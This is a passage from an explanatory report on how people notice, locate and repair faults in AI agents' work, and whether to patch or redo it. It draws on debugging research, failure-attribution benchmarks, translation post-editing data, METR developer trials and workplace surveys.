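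People who don't search systematically tend to look where the trouble is most obvious, which is often after the step that caused it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem "downstream contamination", in which the steps that inherit a mistake may look worse than the one that introduced it. In one of their examples, an agent made an unremarkable-looking click on the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and then made further mistakes while trying to recover. Their study covers automated methods, which tend to pick the conspicuous later steps, but a person skimming a long record for error messages could easily do the same.

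### How experts and novices search

Vessey (1984) studied how people search for a fault by asking sixteen professional programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane to think aloud while they debugged a program that produced a sales report. The program was supposed to print the branch, salesperson and customer numbers only when they changed. Vessey had disabled the line that switched off a "this number has changed" marker, for branches in one version and for customers in the other. As a result, after the first change the program kept reprinting numbers that should have appeared once. The programmers received the code, some of the input, and both the correct and the faulty output. They knew the report was wrong and had to find out why and correct it.

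Vessey classed eight programmers as experts and eight as novices by how smoothly they worked, counting how often they switched activity, went back to recheck the problem, or jumped to another part of the material. The experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average and the novices 28 minutes 3 seconds. All five programmers who proposed wrong corrections were in the novice group.

The method partly produces these differences, because Vessey sorted the programmers by their behaviour in the same session, and someone who keeps going back over the code will take longer. Years in the job were evidently a poor guide to who could find this fault. The managers' classification, made beforehand and mostly on length of service, separated the programmers much less well (20 minutes 24 seconds against 23 minutes 19 seconds), and the fastest of the sixteen had worked as a programmer for two weeks.

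In the recordings, experts tended to search breadth-first, building up a picture of how the whole program worked before they settled on a cause. Several novices searched depth-first, pursuing one suspicion until they had to drop it. The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices', and only one programmer, an expert, hypothesized the right cause before finding it. Vessey concluded that the crucial difference was how committed the programmers were to their guesses. Experts treated theirs as tentative and so noticed evidence against them, while four novices were so sure of theirs that they either didn't work out how the program was structured or didn't test their proposed change. Two novices kept making changes in the hope that the researcher would accept one.

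The most common wrong hypothesis was that the program failed to clear the old line before printing the next, which accounted for nine of the 19 hypotheses that programmers stated. If that had been true, the report would have been wrong from the start, but it was correct until the first change of branch or customer. Programmers could have rejected the idea by working out what else it would cause and checking the output for it. Instead, they tended to search the code for the instruction they believed was missing.

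One novice found the faulty line in about 13 and a half minutes but needed another 25 to be sure he was right, because he didn't yet understand how the program worked.

Research on plant operators and electronics repairers also describes a choice between symptomatic and topographic search. In a symptomatic search, a person matches the pattern of symptoms to a fault seen before. In a topographic search, the person follows the layout of the system and compares its actual state with its normal state point by point, as in half-splitting. Symptomatic search is very fast when the fault is familiar. An analyst who remembers that refunds caused the last surplus would go straight to the list after step 3. An unfamiliar fault usually calls for topographic search, but people tend to keep using a routine that worked before even when the situation has changed. Skilled repairers can be very effective without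 much theoretical knowledge of the equipment, but their skill comes from seeing many faults in similar machines. People who supervise AI agents may find that skill harder to build, since a new model may fail in different ways from the one it replaces.

*A method for cognitive task analysis* (Schaafstal and Schraagen, 1992) divides what a diagnostician knows into the overall strategy for a task, the local procedures for carrying out each part, and the underlying knowledge of the domain. Half-splitting belongs to the overall strategy, and someone who learned it in a chemical plant could use it on a sales report. But they would still have to learn how to open the agent's intermediate files and how this retailer's database marks a refund.

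### Which step was decisive?

Researchers who study AI agents have their own version of localisation, called failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a task to fail. Many of the systems they study are teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and instructs others that browse the web, read files or write code.

A failed run may contain many mistakes, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the one that much later work uses. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, leave every earlier step as it was, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and let the later actions be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The mistake is decisive if this turns failure into success:

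Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the decisive error step is the earliest of them.

The definition's phrase about later actions can be read in two ways. Suppose the sales agent fails to remove the refunds at step 3 and uses a wrong exchange rate at step 4, and either mistake alone would make the total wrong. On the first reading, correcting step 3 means that everything afterwards goes right as well, so the run succeeds and step 3 is decisive. On the second, the agent still uses the wrong rate after step 3 is corrected, so the run fails. The run also fails if only step 4 is corrected, because the refunds are still included. On this reading, a run with two fatal errors has no decisive step.

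The wording favours the first reading, which at least gives an answer. But under that reading, as long as the task was achievable, the first mistake in the run always counts as decisive, whether or not it did any harm. Suppose the agent exports two months of orders in step 1 instead of one, the date filter in step 3 removes the extra month, and only the refunds do lasting damage. If someone corrects step 1 and all later steps then go right, the run succeeds, so the harmless slip in step 1 counts as decisive.

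| | Two fatal mistakes, in steps 3 and 4 | Harmless slip in step 1, fatal mistake in step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps all go right | Step 3 | Step 1 |
| Later mistakes remain | No decisive step | Step 3 |

Zhang and colleagues clearly didn't intend this, since they write that not every mistake leads to failure. In practice, their annotators followed a guideline to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, with some allowance for subjectivity, and then to choose a step by that agent. When two agents make fatal mistakes, annotators following this guideline would choose the worse mistake, whereas the formal rule requires the earlier one.

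Usually, nobody makes the correction that the definition describes. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, an AI judge reads the record and estimates which correction would have made the run succeed. A person who labels a failure by reading the record is also predicting the outcome of a run that never took place.

Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, they assign the failure to the checker, because the run was still recoverable until then. Suppose the sales agent had a ninth step that compared the total with the bank, and that step wrongly passed $520,000. Under this rule, the decisive step would be the comparison, whereas under the rule of Zhang and colleagues it would be the refund filter or something earlier. The annotator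 still has to decide which recoveries were reasonable to expect, because an agent could in principle discover its mistake and start again at almost any point before the end.

According to *DCFA* (2026), other researchers try to find the mistake that set off a cascade of errors, or to list every error in the run. A person asked where an agent went wrong therefore needs to know which of these to find.

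### How long it takes, and how often people agree

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark consists of 184 records of failed runs from 127 systems, on tasks such as answering questions that require web research. Three experts on AI agents each labelled a third of the records, then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and finally checked one another's labels. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of combined work per record, even though 126 of the 184 runs had no more than ten steps. Some of this time went to checking information outside the records. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, for example, an annotator had to visit the same pages to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

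Each annotator marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. The annotators were specialists with a written guideline and no customer waiting, so an ordinary overseer would probably be unsure more often.

Chen and colleagues tried to give annotators better evidence. Their 220 failed runs include the instructions and context that each agent received as well as what it produced, and their three annotators had at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems. They measured the annotators' agreement, before any discussion, with Krippendorff's alpha:

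α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 0.64 means that the annotators disagreed 36% as much as they would have by chance, not that they agreed on 64% of the runs. For example, if two people guessing would choose different steps 90% of the time, these annotators would have chosen different steps about 32% of the time. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values down to about 0.67. Agreement on the step falls just short of the lower threshold.

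It is unclear how many runs these figures are based on. Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs among the annotators in the first round, but alpha can be calculated only from runs that at least two people labelled.

Experts disagree to some extent even when they don't have to choose a single step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts went through 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Each expert needed about 31 minutes per run for the longer kind, which averaged 33 steps, and 14 minutes for the shorter kind, which averaged eight. The total was about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

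In and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement reflects legitimate differences of view. One expert may think the agents should have searched the web first and so mark the step where they began writing code, while another accepts that approach and marks a bug in the code. That is plausible, but their figures can't separate differences of view from oversights or from one expert being stricter than another. The experts worked independently, and nobody asked them whether they would accept a colleague's mark after hearing the reason for it. AI judges also disagree often, and in *ReCast* (2026) all three agreed on only about half of 1,496 failed runs.

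### Failures with more than one right location

Better annotators would probably not settle every disputed case. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the failures in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues and found the official label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own fatal error. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, an orchestrator told a browsing agent to click on a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers could find no clear error at the labelled step. These seven may include plain labelling mistakes, but in the other two groups a single label would leave out part of what went wrong, however careful the annotator was.

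Ma and colleagues therefore test a diagnosis by acting on it. Their system hypothesizes what went wrong at a step, changes the plan or instruction there, keeps everything before that point, and lets the agents continue. It does this three times because the same agents may act differently from one run to the next. If at least two runs succeed, the hypothesis is validated. If fewer succeed, it is partially validated when at least two runs carried out the change and got measurably further than before, and refuted when they carried out the change but did not get measurably further. All other results are inconclusive.

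One hypothesis was that a browsing agent had failed because it couldn't find a data file, but the record showed that it had already opened the file. When told to open it again, the agent did, but the task still failed, which refuted the diagnosis. In another case, the system told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down by one screen. That result was inconclusive because nobody had tested the idea. On the harder tasks, 58% to 67% of the attempts were inconclusive. People then studied some of these cases, gave the agent a scrolling tool and better handling of PDF files, and found that it could then solve three of those tasks.

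With a test of this kind, people can observe whether a change works instead of arguing about labels, and there can be several correct answers. The retailer might get the right total by changing the filter, the agent's instructions or the database. If each change works, it makes little sense to insist that only one of them identifies the fault.

But a successful rerun doesn't prove that the change fixed the fault. The agents might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so a fair test also reruns the task without the change and compares the results. A change can also produce the right answer without fixing the fault, as when someone tells the agent the correct total. Trying the same change on other months' orders would expose this.

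The best diagnosis also depends on its purpose. *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, a report on diagnosis in industry, maintenance and medicine, distinguishes diagnosis aimed at explanation, compensation, repair or punishment. If the retailer only wants next month's report to be right, it only needs to find a place where a correction works. If it wants the company that supplied the agent to pay for the error, it has to find out whether the original instructions mentioned refunds, even if rewriting them is the quickest repair.

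## What does it take to put the work right, and when is it better to start again?

Once someone has flagged the sales report, the retailer can patch it, tell the agent to redo it, have an employee produce it by hand, or discard it. Patching is the only option that always requires a diagnosis, which may take longer than the rest of the repair, so starting again can be faster even when the fault turns out to be a single line.

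| Option | What the person must know | Does it require a diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the faulty part | Where the fault is, what the correct version looks like and what depends on it | Yes, at least the location and usually the cause |
| Tell the AI to redo the work | What is wrong with the result, and how to judge the next one | No, but without one the AI may repeat the fault |
| Produce it by hand | How to do the job | No |
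| Discard it | What the work is worth | No |

The longer a patch has to last, the more diagnosis it needs. An analyst who knows only that refunded orders are still in the list after step 3 can delete them from this month's list. But to keep refunded orders out of next month's list, someone has to know why the agent left them in.

A person who already knows the correction can often make it faster than they can describe it to the AI. In an example from *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks* (2025), a student changes one logical operator by hand instead of asking the AI for new code.

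An AI told to redo the work from the same instructions may make the same mistake, but asking again takes so little effort that people may be tempted to skip the diagnosis. If the mistake was including refunded orders, adding "Leave out refunded orders" to the instructions would help, but only someone who knows what went wrong would know to add that.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes what can happen without that knowledge. Programmers used an AI model to help correct bugs and ran the corrections through a verifier, a tool that checks whether code meets its specification. When the model's suggestion was wrong, some of them kept trying a correction, seeing it fail and adjusting it. On the hardest tasks, which the model couldn't solve, they usually still didn't understand the cause of the bug after several rounds. A current model might well solve those tasks, but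 a person could get stuck in the same way on any task too hard for the model.

Preparing the report by hand avoids the agent's fault, though the employee can make mistakes too. The agent's version is still useful for comparison, since any difference between the two reports points to an error in at least one.

Programmers often discard short pieces of AI code instead of repairing them. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracked what 1,141 developers did with code completions, the snippets an AI inserts as a developer types. The developers abandoned 31% of completions within 15 minutes of accepting them. They mostly kept a completion nearly intact or removed it, and in 36% of cases their own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. Some of the deleted code may have been correct but unwanted, and a snippet takes much less work to replace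 than an eight-step report. Liang and colleagues also cite research by Nam and colleagues on about 1,000 Google developers. After accepting an AI's edit, those developers edited the code by hand 62% of the time and prompted the AI again 12% of the time.

### Why a known fault can still be hard to repair

Programmers who find a bug usually manage to fix it, but the repair may involve much more than the faulty line, and it grows the longer the fault goes unnoticed. In the sales report, the programmer has to rerun steps 4 to 8 because they all used the wrong list. If a manager has meanwhile rewritten the agent's summary, rerunning step 8 will overwrite the manager's changes. If someone has copied the regional figures into a budget, rerunning steps won't correct those copies, and the programmer has to find out that they exist before anyone can fix them.

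A patch can also replace one silent fault with another. Suppose the programmer changes the filter so that it drops every order with a refund. This month all the refunds were for whole orders, so the new total matches the bank. Next month a customer returns one item out of three, and the filter also drops the two items the customer kept.

Someone repairing an AI's work usually didn't write it, so they have to learn how it fits together before they can change it safely. For the same reason, one of Vessey's novices spent longer making sure a line was faulty than finding it. AI can also give the person doing the repair more to read. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* describes proposed corrections that mixed the right solution with irrelevant changes, which delayed programmers or kept them from reaching a correct fix.

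Finally, the correct version may depend on requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, when a customer buys something in June and returns it in July, a company's accounts department may always subtract the refund from July's sales. A programmer who doesn't know this might subtract it from June's. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial of AI coding tools by the AI evaluation organisation METR, developers reported that the tools didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. METR also had early evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of a requested change, but typically left out documentation, tests or formatting that the project expected.

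### Why a repair needs its own check

People who correct a text can damage the parts that were right. Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026), in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, had 20 translation students correct ChatGPT's Spanish version of a 127-word German news item about inflation. The researchers annotated 132 errors and unnecessary changes. In 28 cases, a student replaced something correct with something wrong, and in another 37, one acceptable wording with another. Twelve students made all 65 of these changes, while the other eight made only necessary and correct ones. The students' German was limited, so professionals would presumably introduce fewer errors.

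*BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) uses a scheme that records such damage separately. It classes corrections of errors in the machine's draft as successful, incomplete or unsuccessful, and also records errors the editor left alone. It classes edits to text that had no error as improving it, making no difference or introducing an error. Counting only the original errors that remain would miss those the editor introduced.

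AI-made repairs need checking too. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), developers rejected 46% of the fixes that four coding agents proposed, although a rejected fix isn't always faulty.

After confirming the sales report's new total of $480,000, someone also has to check that the charts, regional figures and summary match it, and that the filter still keeps the orders it should. A made-up order with one of its three items returned would expose the partial-refund mistake. The programmer who wrote the patch has already overlooked that case, so a colleague may be more likely to think of it.

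### A rule for choosing

To choose between patching and redoing the work, a person can add up the time each would take and the expected loss from errors that remain afterwards:

Cost of patching = diagnosis + patch + recheck + (chance of a remaining error × cost of a missed error)

Cost of redoing = new version + check + (chance of a remaining error × cost of a missed error)

The better option is the one with the lower total. Both sums need a single unit, so suppose that an error that slips through costs 600 minutes of work to sort out. The other figures are also invented:

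| Minutes | Patch, slow diagnosis | Patch, quick diagnosis | Redo by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Patch or new version | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Check | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Expected loss from remaining errors | 5% × 600 = 30 | 5% × 600 = 30 | 2% × 600 = 12 |
| Total | 95 | 75 | 92 |

Patching the work is better than redoing it if diagnosis takes less than 37 minutes. It is much better at 20 minutes and slightly worse at 40. The choice also depends on how much time a missed error would waste. With a 40-minute diagnosis, patching takes 15 minutes less work than redoing but is 3 percentage points more likely to leave an error, so it takes less time on average if a missed error would waste less than 500 minutes.

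The 5% chance of a remaining error depends on the recheck. Suppose that one patch in five leaves an error or causes a new one, and that the recheck catches three quarters of these. Without the recheck, the chance of a remaining error would be 20% and the expected loss would be 120 minutes instead of 30. The 15-minute check saves an expected 90 minutes, less the time spent fixing any errors it catches.

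People rarely know beforehand how long a diagnosis will take, so it may help to set a time limit. If the analyst finds the fault in 20 minutes, the whole job takes 75 minutes. If the analyst gives up then and redoes the work, it takes 20 + 92 = 112 minutes. Trying for 20 minutes is therefore faster on average than redoing the work immediately if the chance of finding the fault is above about 54%.

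Time already spent shouldn't affect the decision. An analyst who has searched for 40 minutes and expects to need only 10 more should continue, because the rest of the repair will take 65 minutes (10 + 10 + 15 + 30) and redoing the work would still take 92.

The calculation changes if the AI redoes the work, since a person may need only 5 minutes to write a new instruction. With a 20-minute check, this is better than redoing the work by hand as long as the chance of a remaining error is below about 11%. That chance depends largely on whether the AI repeats its mistake and whether the checker would notice.

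These figures all cover a single report. The retailer needs one every month, and an employee who makes this month's by hand leaves the faulty filter in place. Even with the slow diagnosis, patching the filter takes only three minutes longer this month than making the report by hand, and the retailer won't have to repeat the diagnosis.

Anyone who uses the rule has to estimate the times, and studies of translators and programmers have found that people can misjudge them badly.

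### Correcting a translation or starting from scratch

For years, translation agencies have had to choose between having a translator correct a machine's draft, which the industry calls post-editing, and having one translate the original from scratch. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) compared the two using one agency's records from January 2019 to mid-2021. The records covered 879 linguists and 11 language pairs, with about 66 million words translated from scratch and 24 million post-edited.

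On average, translators processed 66% more words per hour when post-editing, so a text of a given length took roughly 40% less time. The gain varied greatly between languages, and post-editing was 130% faster from English to French but 7% slower from English to Swedish. It was also slightly slower from English to Polish once Terribile removed extreme values from both sets of data. Translators averaged 520 words an hour in the remaining 89% of Polish post-editing jobs, compared with 544 when translating from scratch. Post-editing had looked faster on average only because of a few extremely high speeds, at least one of which was almost certainly a recording error.

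These figures probably make post-editing look somewhat better than it is. The agency chose which texts to post-edit, and these were typically well structured and often repetitive, so they may have been easier to translate by either method. The software also removed any period of more than two minutes without activity, so it missed longer stretches of research. However, machine translation has improved since 2021.

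In these records, the size of a correction is also a poor guide to the time it takes. Some agencies use edit distance, the share of characters that the translator changed, to measure productivity or set pay. Terribile found that edit distance did not correlate strongly with speed. One likely reason is that it leaves out most of the work, since a translator may have to read and compare a whole paragraph to find the one word that needs changing.

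Translators don't always know whether correcting machine translation is faster for them than translating from scratch. In *Perception vs. reality*, twenty media professionals corrected the output of an older kind of machine translation and also translated comparable texts from scratch. They thought correcting was slower in all four language directions, but it was faster in one and marginally faster in another.

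### METR's trials with programmers

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial made the opposite mistake. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

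Correcting the AI's work accounted for part of the extra time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem, then undid all the changes and wrote the code without it. But in screen recordings, developers spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. For a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, that is about 11 minutes, less than the 19 minutes lost. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and sitting idle.

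The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools date from early 2025. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, having worked on them for five years on average, so they had less to gain from help. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
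| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, 10 developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second experiment weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others.

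Two later estimates are much higher but less reliable. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with an AI agent in January 2026. The figures cover only tasks they chose to use the agent for, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the overall gain. METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

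Programmers using current tools therefore probably save time overall, but these later figures don't show how much time they spend correcting the AI's work, or whether patching it is quicker than redoing it.

### Reworking a colleague's AI output

When one employee passes on faulty AI work, a colleague may have to repair it. Researchers at Stanford and the consulting firm BetterUp called such work "workslop" in 2025, meaning AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to advance the task. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that they surveyed 1,150 workers. According to Scott's *The Workslop Crisis*, about 40% said they had received workslop, and each instance took around two hours to rework.

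Newer surveys also find that rework is common, and they too rely on self-reports. Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager’s Workload* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 American workers. In that survey, 57% of managers, 63% of top executives and 38% of employees who don't manage anyone said they had fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI. HRD's *Workers’ AI errors proving costly to employers* describes another survey, in which 59% of managers said they had spent extra time correcting or redoing tasks because of AI errors.

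AI can save time even when its output needs rework. In a survey by the software company Zapier, 58% of workers said they spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, but 92% said AI made them more productive (Tech Newsday, *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*, 2026). About half of the 1,000 AI users surveyed by Connext Global said that fixing AI output takes as long as doing the task by hand (People Matters, *Around 50% say 'fixing' AI outputs takes as long as doing the*). If they are right, repairing that output saves them no time over starting again by hand, but METR's trial is a good reason not to rely on such estimates.

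Respondents may also blame AI for a colleague's carelessness. People fixed one another's work before AI, so the share who do it now doesn't show how much rework AI has added.

Company records avoid some of these problems. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises an analysis by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who used data from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, their developers submitted 23% more changes for review. The share of changes for which reviewers requested corrections nearly doubled, and the average time from submission to acceptance rose by 49%. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, it rose from about 7 days to 10.5. Changes may spend most of that time waiting in a queue, so the reviewers' work may not have increased as much. Chen and Stratton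 found no statistically significant increase in completed software.

When one person uses the AI and another repairs its work, the decision rule has to count both people's time. In the worked example, an employee who skips the recheck saves 15 minutes but adds 90 minutes of expected loss, most of which may fall on a manager.

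## Are noticing, diagnosing and repairing separate skills?

Whether noticing, diagnosing and repairing are separate skills affects whom an employer should choose as a checker. One person can do all three with a faulty sales report, which may suggest that they depend on a single ability. If they do, it makes sense to choose whoever does the work best. But if finding faults is a different skill, someone else may be better at it, and if it is an easier one, the employer could hire a less skilled checker for less money.

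There are three views of the matter:

- On the nested view, whoever can produce the work can diagnose it, and whoever can diagnose it can flag it.
- On the separate view, each task needs knowledge of its own, so a person can be good at one and poor at another.
- On the easier-to-judge view, more people can recognise bad work than can make good work.

The nested and easier-to-judge views are compatible. Skill at production could be enough for finding faults (the nested view) without being necessary (the easier-to-judge view). Both would be true if every competent analyst could find the faults and many other people could too. According to the separate view, skill at production isn't enough. A good programmer who can't find bugs is therefore evidence against the nested view, but a sharp critic who can't program is not.

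### Is it enough to be able to make the work?

Anyone who can produce a piece of work can check it by producing it again and comparing the results. Suppose an analyst prepares the sales report from the orders and gets $480,000, but the agent's total is different. The analyst can flag the report because the totals differ, trace the fault to step 3 because the two lists of orders first differ after that step, and use their own list as the correction. Diagnosis also seems to include flagging, since nobody can find the step where a report went wrong without seeing that it went wrong.

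This argument for the nested view works best when there is only one right answer. Two programmers can write the same function in different ways, and two good summaries may not share a sentence, so a difference between the analyst's version and the agent's doesn't always mean there is an error. The two versions can also agree and both be wrong, since an analyst who has never thought about partial refunds will mishandle them just as the agent did.

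Redoing the work also takes as long as not using the AI, so people who handed the job over to save time will usually read the AI's version instead. Reading for faults is a different task from writing, because a writer works from the requirements towards a result, while someone looking for a fault works back from the result to a cause, often with only a suspicion to go on.

Skill at diagnosis doesn't guarantee skill at flagging either. Diagnosis normally starts after someone has flagged the output, as it did for Vessey's programmers, so a person who is excellent at tracing a known fault may never look for one in a report that seems fine.

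### Does each task have its own knowledge?

The view that these are separate skills starts from what people need to know. In *Current Status and Perspectives of Debugging in the K12 Classroom*, Michaeli and Romeike (2019) reviewed research on debugging, which means finding and fixing errors in code. They cite Ducassé and Emde's classification of what someone debugging may need to know: what the program should do, what it actually does, the programming language, programming in general, typical bugs, and techniques for finding them. Someone can write a correct program without using the last two. The sales report also required different kinds of knowledge. The accounts employee knew which two totals should agree, the analyst knew how to open the agent's intermediate files, and the programmer had to find out who had copied the regional figures into a budget.

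Researchers who studied industrial plants separated these tasks in both their definitions and their simulators. Jelsma and Bijlstra describe two simulators, TASK and FAULT, in which people only have to find the faulty element in a network, and a third, PLANT, in which they detect, diagnose and compensate for faults. They also cite evidence that traditional training spent more time on the theory of how a plant works than its usefulness justified, which suggests that understanding a plant is not enough to manage its faults.

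Tasks that require different knowledge don't always require separate abilities. City and motorway driving require some different knowledge, but most people who are good at one are good at the other. Skills can also look separate because researchers leave a shared skill off their lists. Michaeli and Romeike, for example, consider understanding the program clearly necessary for debugging, but they left it out of their list of debugging skills because they count it as a general programming skill.

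Diagnosis and repair also both include flagging. When the analyst searches the eight steps by halving, each check, such as whether the list is right after step 4, is a small act of flagging. The recheck at the end of a repair is another. A person who was very bad at flagging could therefore do neither diagnosis nor repair well.

### Is judging easier than making?

People who think work is easier to judge than to produce usually argue that checking a solution takes less work than finding one. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 can try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and will succeed at the 24th. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes a single multiplication. Computer scientists study a large class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, however long they took to find.

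Multiplying the factors settles the question because it tests everything the problem requires. A program, however, has to give the right result for every input it may receive, and no practicable number of passing examples proves that it does. One failing example proves the program wrong, and almost anyone can confirm that example in seconds, but somebody has to find it first. The argument therefore shows how easy it is to confirm a fault that somebody has already exposed. A person who has to flag a silent fault must first search for an input that exposes it, which is like searching for the factors.

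Sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a person can understand a practice fully by talking with its practitioners for long enough, without ever doing the work. They call this "interactional expertise" and argue that it can support technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. They think peer review would be impossible without it, and use it to explain how people can coach a sport they never played. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their earlier book, gives the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without any experience of tiling.

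Their evidence includes a test called the imitation game. A judge questions a practitioner and someone who has only learned the field's language, and tries to tell which is which. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers on their best-known result, in which judges couldn't distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. The colour-blind participants had heard others talk about colour all their lives.

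Collins, a sociologist, provides a more demanding example. In 2000, after several years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, about its planned four-kilometre detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level, so the large detectors only had to match it over a greater length. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which the large detectors would need, and it hadn't. Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise missing from his data, but he considered this a technical problem rather than a fundamental one. Collins was drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist and couldn't have built a detector himself, but he identified a condition that the evidence didn't cover, which is what a person needs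 to do to flag a silent fault.

The example is less encouraging for employers than it sounds. Collins needed years of immersion to ask that question, and he later wrote that interactional expertise is hardly ever enough for a judgement like Barish's. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't. Their tests measure whether people can talk like practitioners. When Collins passed an imitation game as a physicist, the rules excluded mathematical questions, and he didn't have to tell faulty designs from sound ones. According to the notes on their earlier book, people can make judgements based on a real grasp of the subject only about those with less expertise than themselves, which is a problem for someone checking an AI that knows more about the subject than they do.

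Collins and Evans make a good case that people can learn to judge work they can't do. It is less clear that judging is easier than doing, since Collins took about as long to learn to judge as many people spend training for a profession. Their account fits the view that judging and doing are separate skills at least as well as it fits the view that judging is easier.

### What the older studies found

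Landeweerd (1979) studied 87 trainee plant operators and linked one kind of mental representation of a process to searching for faults and another to correcting them. We would expect this if diagnosis and repair draw on different knowledge. But these links are correlations, so they can't establish that teaching someone one of the representations would improve only the matching task.

Katz and Anderson separated the tasks more sharply in four experiments with students who knew the programming language LISP reasonably well. The students had most of their difficulty finding the line that contained a bug, and could usually fix the bug once they had found it. They also searched their own programs differently from other students' programs. In the fourth experiment, a student's search method affected which lines they looked at, but made no substantial difference to how well they judged whether a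 chosen line was correct or how well they corrected it. Katz and Anderson also concluded that the skills for understanding a program aren't necessarily connected to the skills for locating its errors, according to *Exploring the Barriers and Factors that Influence Debugger Usage for Students* (Ko, Bose and colleagues, 2023).

These programs were short, and the results on debugging other people's code are the most relevant to checking AI work. Michaeli and Romeike point out that understanding the program is a much larger part of debugging when someone else wrote it. Skill at writing code may therefore matter more for debugging AI-written code than it did when students debugged their own.

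Fitzgerald and colleagues (2008) tested the nested view almost directly with 21 students from seven colleges and universities. Zander, Simon and colleagues, who analysed the same students' strategies in *Debugging*, explain that the students first wrote a solution to a typical introductory programming problem and then debugged a version that contained logic errors. The students had therefore shown how well they could write such a program just before they began debugging.

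Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers, but some of the good programmers debugged badly. If producing a program were enough for diagnosing one, those students shouldn't exist. The students as a group found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of the ones they found. Of every 100 bugs, they missed 30, found but failed to fix 2, and fixed 68, so nearly all their failures were failures to find the bug. (Language models have a similar weakness, and often correct an error that someone points out to them after failing to find it themselves.)

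The 97% probably makes repair look easier than it is. It covers only the bugs that students found, and the ones they missed may also have been harder to fix. In short exercises, a correction often changes only a single line, with no regional figures or budgets that depend on it. The students also knew that they were looking for bugs, so the study didn't test whether they would otherwise have noticed that anything was wrong.

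Zander and colleagues report that some students noticed errors without having to search, because the code "just didn't look right". These students flagged and located those errors in a single glance, which is hard to describe as using two separate skills.

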